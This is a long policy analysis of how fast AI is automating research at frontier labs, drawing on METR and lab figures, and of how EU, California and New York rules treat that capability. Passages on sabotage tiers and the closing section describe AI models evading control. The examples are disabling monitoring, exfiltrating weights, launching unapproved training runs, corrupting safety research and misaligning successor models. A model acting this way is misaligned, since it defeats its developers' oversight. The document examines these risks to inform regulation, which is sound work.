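In Anthropic's April experiment, which can seem to conflict with the study, Claude agents worked on a problem that had a numerical score to improve, unlike the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set. The problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly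 to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic has tried to test research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, which is five months older. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher had room to do better. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend from model to model is therefore more informative than the 64%.

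*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways that task tests mislead. Answers may leak into a model's training data, which inflates its score. Most tests have the agent work alone, whereas companies pair agents with people. Models also become too capable for the tests to measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On this measure, Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

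### Counting AI's work inside a company

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The company counts the lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

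Neither number measures how much research gets done. If engineers dictated to Claude exactly what they would have typed themselves, the share would approach 100% and the pace of research would barely change. The amount of code merged is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

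Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimated what an eightfold increase in code would mean for researchers' output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic model, their output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. This result hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes. But if AI's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment, the real increase in code is only 4.4 times, and researchers' output is about 1.8 to 2.1 times as high. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times.

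The company's overall research would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up from labour alone is researcher output raised to the power 0.55. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require them to be 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would mean automating more than 90% of coding.

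Developers can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment with early 2025 models, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Opus 4.6 was low-risk, and found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

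Anthropic's most systematic usage figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated this. The company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

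This measure is more useful than a count of code because it also covers planning and analysis. But Claude did both the investigating and the rating, and outsiders don't have the records to repeat it. The figure also describes how AI takes part in the work, but it doesn't measure how much that work improves the model.

OpenAI's headline figure measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours as one workday. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. OpenAI published further measurements on November 18, also under the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), OpenAI reported that agent-workdays per researcher had risen elevenfold in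 five months.

That is growth of about 60% a month, but the total measures an input to research rather than its results. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding an improvement, and a researcher can start ten agents as easily as one. OpenAI makes a similar point about all its activity measures, and expects overall progress to rise more slowly than they do. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

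OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring useful work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. In the September figures, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

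Anthropic has a good reply to the objection that code is not research. It argues that breakthroughs in AI are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work and people spend their time choosing directions, each person can direct far more research than before, even if AI never acquires good judgement. This makes it plausible that heavy use of AI speeds up research, but it doesn't establish by how much, because the choice of direction or the supply of computing power may still limit the pace.

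Usage figures can also cover how closely people check AI's work, which the other measures miss. Along with the 26%, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors agents. One system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

### How much faster progress has become

The best outside evidence on pace is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

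METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

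Unreleased models affect this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress. The scores of internal models make that interpretation hard to defend. Anyone without access to those scores could miss an acceleration for months.

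Faster progress does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were a new technique that did not require AI to do the research. They cannot fully explain METR's result, since they first appeared during its baseline period, but another technique could have had a similar effect. A developer could also progress faster by buying more computing power. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not account for the acceleration. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

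### How much of the increase AI explains

Suppose progress runs at 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The increase is 1.0 and AI's part of it is 0.8, so AI alone would have raised the rate from 1.0 to 1.8. In general, if r is the new rate as a multiple of the old one and s is AI's share of the increase, AI alone would raise the rate to 1 + s(r − 1).

METR calls the 80% a guess, so other shares are worth trying. The table shows the formula's results for the example and for three of METR's estimates.

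| Overall rate, compared with the old one | AI explains 50% | AI explains 80% | AI explains 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 (the example) | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's confidence interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

A threshold of two years' progress in one corresponds to a rate of 2.0. At 1.8, a developer makes a little under 22 months' worth of the old progress in a year, so the developer in the example would fall just short if a rule required AI alone to double the pace. Meeting such a rule would require an overall rate of 2.25 if AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, or 3.0 if it were responsible for 50%. Anthropic's test of pace applies to the overall rate, not to AI's part alone, so the developer would meet it if AI's share were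 80%, and probably if it were 50% too.

The formula also assumes that the causes of acceleration add together. If they multiply, as when better tools make extra computing power more productive, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Choices like these matter less than the uncertainty in the overall rate. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were close to 1.3 or to 3, which would mean that one year brings between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old rate.

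### Doubts about the METR estimate

METR's result depends on how it analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave accelerations of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Which explanation is right matters for judging whether the acceleration has reached a threshold of 2.0.

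Even a correct benchmark estimate might not describe research ability. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour problems with automatically checkable answers, and that developers now train models on such problems. Gains on them may not extend to the abilities a model would need to improve itself. He accepts that the new abilities are no less real for having come from this training. Computers can also often check code, and writing code is much of AI research. Because benchmarks favour checkable problems, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but this limit is easy to omit. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its opening summary did not mention the kind of task.

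Anthropic's redactions are the most serious difficulty. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so it could support a lower or a higher estimate. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, and may be right.

METR had some protection against misuse of the redactions. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used them and whether its findings depended on them, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic and METR as having close ties to the industry. METR was not paid, which answers part of that concern, but it still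 needed Anthropic's consent to do the work and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

On balance, the evidence makes it likely that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, and plausible that AI contributed substantially. It isn't precise enough to show whether the pace had doubled by October 2026.

### What a legal measure would need

The EU's Code calls on developers to define measurable risk levels, and some of the 2026 bills would require them to disclose figures on automated research. Such rules need a fixed baseline, but current figures use different ones. OpenAI's thresholds refer to 2024, METR's estimate refers to March 2024 through October 2025, and Anthropic's article gives the baseline for its eightfold increase in code as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. A rule would have to name the period and the index, and state whether the increase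 must come from AI alone.

It will also become harder to establish what research would look like without AI. METR tried to repeat its experiment on programmers' productivity, but by 2026 so many programmers preferred to work with AI that it could not run a proper trial. A regulator who wants a comparison with work done by people alone would do better to collect the data now. Estimates of the pace of research lag behind the research, so a law would need to combine them with earlier signs from task tests and usage figures.

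Measuring AI's contribution also requires internal data, especially unreleased models' scores, staff numbers and the use of computing power. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this from competitors, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. The figures they suggest for this include how a company divides its computing power between activities, what share of its research spending goes to computing, and how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Each can mislead if read alone. For example, spending on computing may rise because chips have become more expensive, but that explanation is less convincing if staff numbers and time spent on research tasks change as well.

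Finally, someone other than the developer has to check the result. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic estimated a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Both versions were defensible, but METR, which could read both, noticed that a reader of the public one would have thought the speedup was further from the threshold.

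Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations permanently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and a role in verifying figures such as the 26%. This would make Anthropic's claims much easier to check, but the arrangement is voluntary and covers one company. To prove that a developer had crossed a threshold, a regulator would also need the power to obtain the evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

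## How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice treat AI research capability

The Code mentions automated AI R&D in two places. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the factors that can give rise to a systemic risk, and it names AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible cause of loss of control. A signatory must set thresholds for loss of control, but it can choose which abilities the thresholds measure, and AI research need not be one of them. The first draft of the Code would have given signatories less choice.

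### How automated AI R&D lost its own category

The first draft of the Code of Practice came out on November 14, 2024. It listed six systemic risks for every signatory to address, including "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development". The others were cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters worried that automation could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. They drew on a public consultation and a workshop with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

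That draft also tied thresholds directly to capabilities. Signatories would have sorted their models' dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, including at least one tier they considered intolerable without safeguards. The drafters' list of dangerous capabilities included self-improvement and the ability to train other models, so a developer whose model was good at AI research would have found it hard to avoid setting a threshold for that ability.

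The separate category disappeared five weeks later, in the second draft of December 19. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) explains that the drafters based this version on feedback on the first. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists five mandatory risks. It renames loss of control "loss of human oversight" and moves automated AI R&D into it as an example, keeping nearly the same words about unpredictable developments. It also adds automated AI R&D to a list of capabilities that signatories would consider when analysing any risk.

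The second draft also changed the tiers, which signatories would now set for each systemic risk and could define by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or other measures. Since AI research was now only an example within a broader risk, no rule guaranteed a threshold for it.

The chairs of the drafting groups gave no specific reason for the move. In a general note on the revised list, they said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", although signatories should consider them in risk analysis. This principle fits the change but does not fully explain it, because cyber offence kept its category even though the first draft had described it only in terms of capabilities. In the second draft, the chairs tied cyber offence to a harm, large-scale cyberattacks. They could have done the same for automated AI R&D by naming a harm such as a developer losing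 track of what its automated researchers are building. That harm is so close to loss of control that merging the two categories may have seemed natural.

The chairs' published criteria for choosing risks do not clearly rule out automated AI R&D either. The chairs gave weight to risks that develop quickly, set off chain reactions or are hard to reverse. They also looked for recognition in international documents and for existing work showing that the risk could be assessed. Anthropic had adopted a threshold for AI R&D two months earlier, so at least some relevant practice already existed.

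Outside comments may have influenced the change. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that some of the draft's risk categories would draw effort away from risks with better evidence. That criticism could apply to automated AI R&D as it stood in 2024, but the chairs do not link the change to any such objection in their note.

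The list seems to have reached its present form by the third draft, which the Commission unveiled on March 11, 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample written to fit that draft, covers the same four risks as the final Code and places automated AI R&D under loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, criticised the third draft for narrowing the range of risks in scope, though AI research had by then been without its own category for almost three months.

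### A source of risk rather than a risk

The Code distinguishes between a risk and a risk source. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Code defines a systemic risk source as a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. Faulty wiring, for example, is a source of fire risk. A law that requires a building's owner to have a fire plan gives the owner a good reason to inspect the wiring, but it does not set a standard for wiring.

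The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3.1. One entry covers the abilities to self-replicate, self-improve or modify the environment in which the model runs, and the next is the ability to automate AI R&D. The list also includes hacking, skills useful for CBRN weapons, and manipulation, which each have a matching entry among the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. Hacking, for instance, matches the risk of large-scale cyberattacks. The ability to automate AI R&D has no matching entry, and its closest link to Appendix 1.4 is through loss of control.

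The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists several possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A signatory might use the word "autonomously" to argue that the last cause doesn't apply to its models. For example, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 but did none of it with full autonomy, so the company could argue that its models were not yet creating or improving AI in the sense the drafters meant.

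That argument is weak. The drafters wrote that loss of control "may emerge from" these causes, so the list is not exhaustive. It includes self-improvement without the word "autonomously", and Appendix 1.3.1 also omits the word when it lists the automation of AI R&D. Still, the phrase fits a closed loop better than research in which AI does most of the work under human direction, which is the stage leading developers have reached.

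The definition is otherwise broad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on safety engineering, compares it with the one in the International AI Safety Report. In that report, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Code has no such condition, so a partial or temporary loss can count. If a developer's staff could no longer follow or correct its models' research, they might be unable to direct those models reliably long before anything irreversible happened.

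A broad definition of loss of control makes it easier to include automated AI R&D, but harder to tell what a signatory has to measure. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of what the term means in practice. Two signatories could therefore assess quite different things as loss of control and both claim to follow the Code.

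### The four fixed risks and the search for others

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to include the four specified risks whenever it identifies a model's systemic risks. The signatory must also search for others by listing risks the model could pose, analysing their nature and sources, and deciding which are systemic. Under the current text, only this search could lead a signatory to identify a separate systemic risk from automated AI R&D.

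The search starts from five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When signatories make their list, they must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. Concentration of power closely matches the danger that one developer automates its research and pulls far ahead of everyone else. A signatory close to that point would have good reason to list that risk.

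The signatory would then decide whether the risk is systemic, using Appendix 1.2. Three characteristics are essential:

- The risk is specific to capabilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users that build on or use the model.

A concentration of power caused by automated research would easily have the first characteristic. It could well have the second, since a large technical lead would affect competition in Europe. The third is more doubtful, because a developer that keeps its best research model to itself has no customers through whom the effects could spread. The effects could still spread through products the model helps build.

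Appendix 1.2 also lists six characteristics that help make a risk systemic but are not required. Automated AI R&D plausibly has five of them: the risk grows with capability, can develop faster than safeguards, can trigger other risks, may be hard to reverse, and needs only a few actors to set it off. The exception is dependence on reach, because a model can transform research inside one company without many users.

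The signatory makes all these judgements itself and may conclude that there is no additional systemic risk. It must describe its process to the AI Office in the Model Report, so the Office can at least see whether the signatory considered the question. If the signatory identifies a further risk, it must write scenarios for how harm could occur, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide what level of risk is acceptable.

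The final Code treats automated AI R&D more narrowly than the second draft in one respect. The second draft would have required signatories to consider this capability when analysing every risk they had identified, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the final text, the list of risk sources that includes this capability formally serves only to identify risks. Signatories must still use what they learn from identifying risks when they model how each one could come about, so a careful signatory would also consider AI research ability in the later steps, although the Code no longer explicitly requires it.

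### What the tiers have to measure

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "appropriate" systemic risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must define these tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may also include a model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and it is not one of the Code's four specified systemic risks.

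Loss of control is one of the Code's four specified systemic risks, so every signatory must define capability tiers for it. A signatory that also identified concentration of power as a systemic risk would have more freedom in how it defined tiers for that risk. For example, it might limit how much more capable its internal models could be than those it sells.

However, Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each risk but not for each source of that risk. A loss-of-control tier could be based on AI research ability or on many other abilities, such as evading human oversight, deceiving evaluators or self-replicating.

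METR's sample frameworks show how much the choice matters. The version for the third draft has an AI R&D tier. A model reaches that tier if it can replace entry-level machine learning researchers at a fraction of the cost, or roughly double the growth of effective computing power. A separate tier covers models that can undermine human control undetected, even under monitoring.

In August 2025, METR updated its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for the final Code and rewrote both tiers. A model now reaches the AI R&D tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. It reaches the other tier, which covers sabotage, if it could, for example, corrupt critical safety research or secretly make its successors misaligned. METR keeps the tiers separate because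 a model's ability to sabotage a company may differ from its ability to automate research.

A signatory could adopt only the sabotage tier and still have a loss-of-control tier based on capabilities. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe METR's definitions and that developers are free to choose others.

A signatory that omitted the AI R&D tier and kept only the sabotage tier would be prepared for a model that worked against it, but would have no plan for an obedient model that did AI research very fast. METR's sample safeguards for the sabotage tier include monitoring the model's written reasoning, limiting its permissions and keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions. At the AI R&D tier, the developer would disclose its models' research abilities to governments and the public, even for models that it uses only internally. Before using a model internally, it would have to make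 the case that the model would neither sabotage the company nor trigger an unsafe acceleration of AI research, and an outside organisation would have to approve that case. The developer would also watch for signs of acceleration and, if necessary, try to coordinate a slower pace with others.

The rule that one tier must remain unreached prevents signatories from keeping only outdated thresholds. For example, Claude Mythos Preview has already reached at least twice the length of METR's eight-hour tier on METR's software tasks. Those tasks differ from machine learning projects, but a signatory that had copied METR's tier and had a comparable model would probably need to add a higher tier and describe the safeguards that tier required.

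Measure 4.1 does not stop a signatory from setting its first AI R&D tier very high. Amazon, a signatory, has set its threshold for AI research at the full replacement of human researchers.

Thresholds based on the pace of progress fit the measure less well than thresholds based on a model's abilities. OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's test of whether AI progress has doubled describes the company's overall progress, which depends on several models, computing power and staff. A signatory could probably use a figure for overall progress as an additional metric, but it would be hard to defend as a tier defined by a model's capabilities. It would also be hard to call that figure strictly measurable, because METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method.

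### When a signatory has to stop, and what it has to forecast

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Reaching a tier does not automatically make a risk unacceptable. The signatory assesses the model with its safeguards in place, using the criteria in its own framework. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must act before it proceeds. It can restrict or withdraw the model, and it must add safeguards as needed and then repeat the assessment.

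Because the measure covers development as well as sale, a loss-of-control tier based on AI research could in principle halt work on a model that no customer has used. Without such a tier, the signatory still has to judge whether its loss-of-control risk and overall systemic risk are acceptable, but it will not have set in advance a level of research ability at which it must have particular safeguards ready. It would make that decision while already benefiting from the model's work.

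Automated research also affects the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires. Signatories must allow for flawed tests, safeguard failures, and improvements in capability after the assessment. If models improve twice as fast as before, then in the six months after an assessment they make gains that used to take a year. A signatory whose research has sped up should therefore leave a wider margin for all four specified risks, including biological weapons and cyber offence, whether or not it has a tier for AI research.

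The Code's forecasting requirement can also cover AI research indirectly. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. If a signatory has a tier for AI research, the AI Office will learn when that signatory expects to reach the next level of automation.

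Even if a signatory has no such tier, its other forecasts depend on how fast research goes. If it expects to reach its next cyber tier in 18 months at the old pace, it will get there in nine if AI doubles that pace. A signatory that counts on this acceleration has to include it among its assumptions, and an estimate that ignores it will be hard to justify. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, so the Office should see these assumptions even if the public does not.

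A signatory may also have to review its framework early if it automates its AI research. Measure 1.3 requires a review at least every 12 months, and sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined. One of the Code's examples is a material change in how the signatory develops models, if that change could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing much of the research to AI is a material change of this kind. At Anthropic, the share of AI R&D that Claude led grew from almost nothing in six months, half the maximum time between reviews. Whether a change of that size requires an early review depends on its foreseeable effect on risk, which the company judges first.

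### The case for a broader reading

Other parts of the AI Act and the Code, including recital 110 of the Act, support giving automated AI R&D more weight than the tier rules alone would. Recitals are introductory statements that explain a law's purpose. They do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. Recital 110 lists risks that international approaches to AI have identified, including CBRN weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Lawmakers thus presented something close to automated AI R&D as a risk in its own right. Samwald and colleagues cite the recital as one basis for their choice of the four specified risks.

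The recital supports the view that signatories should take seriously models that build other models, but it gives little guidance on when acceleration becomes dangerous. Lawmakers did not mention the pace of progress, which was the first draft's main concern. Training another model is also only one part of AI research, and a model that designs experiments for a human team may not train anything itself.

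Article 55 of the Act is binding and covers more than the specified risks. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", so it can cover AI research ability as a source of risk. The duty also applies to developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, if their models qualify. But the article contains no tiers, so it does not by itself require providers to set thresholds.

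A provider could in theory sign the Code, follow every measure in it, and still fail to meet this duty because it neglected a source of systemic risk. The preamble to the third draft stated that providers remained responsible for systemic risks even where the Code had no specific measure for them. The final safety chapter has no equivalent recital, but its objectives include a reminder that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

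The Code's recitals support the same conclusion. Under the precautionary principle in recital (g), signatories should consider where model research and development is heading when they identify risks, especially if the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. This principle suits automated AI R&D because the clearest evidence may arrive only shortly before full automation. Recital (i) calls for a "purposive" interpretation of every measure, guided by the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so that the Code stays relevant as AI changes.

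A purposive reading cannot plausibly add automated AI R&D to the specified risks in Appendix 1. Recital (i) has a special rule for reading the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm, but it applies only in cases of doubt. The appendix clearly lists four specified risks, and automating AI R&D is not one of them. The drafters also had a separate category for it and dropped it, which supports this reading. A purposive reading can still widen what counts as loss of control, or as an appropriate tier for it.

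A better argument is based on the standard for the whole framework. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. METR reads this as a duty to meet and exceed the field's best practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all signatories, already have thresholds for AI research in their frameworks. A leading developer that left AI research out of its loss-of-control tiers would fall behind its peers and would struggle to justify those tiers, as Measure 4.1 requires.

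This argument is strongest for companies whose models already do much of their research. A smaller signatory far from the frontier could reasonably reply that the Code also calls for effort in proportion to the risk. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a leading signatory should have some threshold for AI research. Existing practice cannot show where that threshold should be, because companies' thresholds range from AI that amounts to a good assistant for every researcher (OpenAI) to AI that could replace researchers completely (Amazon).

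### Who could settle the question

The AI Office could resolve much of this without revising the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance. Guidance that a loss-of-control tier should normally take AI research ability into account would fit within the existing text, though restoring the first draft's separate category would require a revision. In a note in the second draft, the Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, since "systemic risk" has to mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, and European Commission records show that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, confirmed the Code as adequate.

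A revision may be slow. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates only in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in July 2027, eight months after Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI R&D. Signatories would also have to sign any update before it applied to them, according to the preamble to the third draft.

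The chairs doubted that the Office could notice in time that a change was needed. They praised its staff but wrote that constant deadlines left nobody with the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit to do this, and endorsed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. Automated AI R&D makes a foresight unit more useful, since the earliest signs of acceleration appear in developers' internal data, not in products on sale.

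The Commission could also act through enforcement, using its power to demand information to ask a signatory why its loss-of-control tiers leave out AI research. Because no measure expressly requires a tier for AI research, the Commission would have to argue that the signatory's tiers were not appropriate, that its framework was not state of the art, or that it had failed to address a source of systemic risk under Article 55. Those arguments would be fairly strong against a developer whose models already lead a large share of its research, but the developer could answer that the drafters considered a separate category for AI research and chose not to keep it.

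## Whether AI research capability fits California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk

The EU's Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not mention it. Both state laws tie a developer's thresholds to their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer must set a threshold for AI research only if that ability could pose such a risk. A model that does research quickly and under supervision probably does not pose one. A model that escapes its developer's control while doing research can meet the definition, but neither law clearly addresses the models that such a model helps to build.

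### California's definition

In the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer will "materially contribute" to a very large harm by developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The harm must reach a minimum size: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

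- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Four exclusions narrow the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. This last exclusion matters most for AI research, because if one developer automated its research and pulled so far ahead that its competitors lost $100 billion in market value, none of that loss would count.

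### Why ordinary AI research falls outside it

AI research is not one of the three kinds of conduct. It is legal, and a model that does it for its developer harms nobody directly. Skill at hacking does correspond to one of the three, the item on cyberattacks and crimes. That item applies only where there is no meaningful human oversight, and people at Anthropic still supervised the research that Claude led in August 2026. A research model's own conduct would count only if it committed a crime unsupervised or escaped control while doing the research.

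The requirement of a single incident causes a second problem. If AI research speeds up until defences can no longer keep pace, the danger grows over several generations of models, and there may be no single event for a prosecutor to identify. The process could still end in one, such as the release of an engineered virus, but the legally relevant conduct would then be a later model's help with the virus rather than the research that produced that model.

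The bill's history counts against reading "incident" to cover a chain of linked events. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the legislature later removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". A year of automated research is much easier to describe as a course of conduct than as an incident. A court might still adopt the broader reading, since the act does not define "incident" and courts must construe it liberally, but liberal construction cannot add a fourth item to the definition's closed list of three.

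### A model that evades control while doing research

AI research could meet the definition most directly through the third kind of conduct. SB 53 does not define "evading" control, but its ordinary meaning covers a research agent that disables its monitoring, copies its own weights to an outside server or starts training runs that nobody approved. Research also gives a model unusual opportunities to do these things, because it requires access to training code and computing power.

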